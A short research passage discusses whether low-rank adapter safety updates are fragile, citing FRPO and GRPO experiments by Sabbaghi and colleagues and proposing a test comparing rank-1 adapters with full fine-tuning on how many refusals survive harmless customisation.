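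The FRPO experiments are the best evidence that small changes needn't be fragile. Sabbaghi and colleagues used rank-64 adapters to add safety to both the FRPO and GRPO models, but the FRPO models kept it longer, so rank can't be the only thing that determines how well a safety update lasts. A direct test would be to train copies of one model to the same safety score, some with a rank-1 adapter and some with full fine-tuning, then customise them all on the same harmless data and compare how many refusals each loses.
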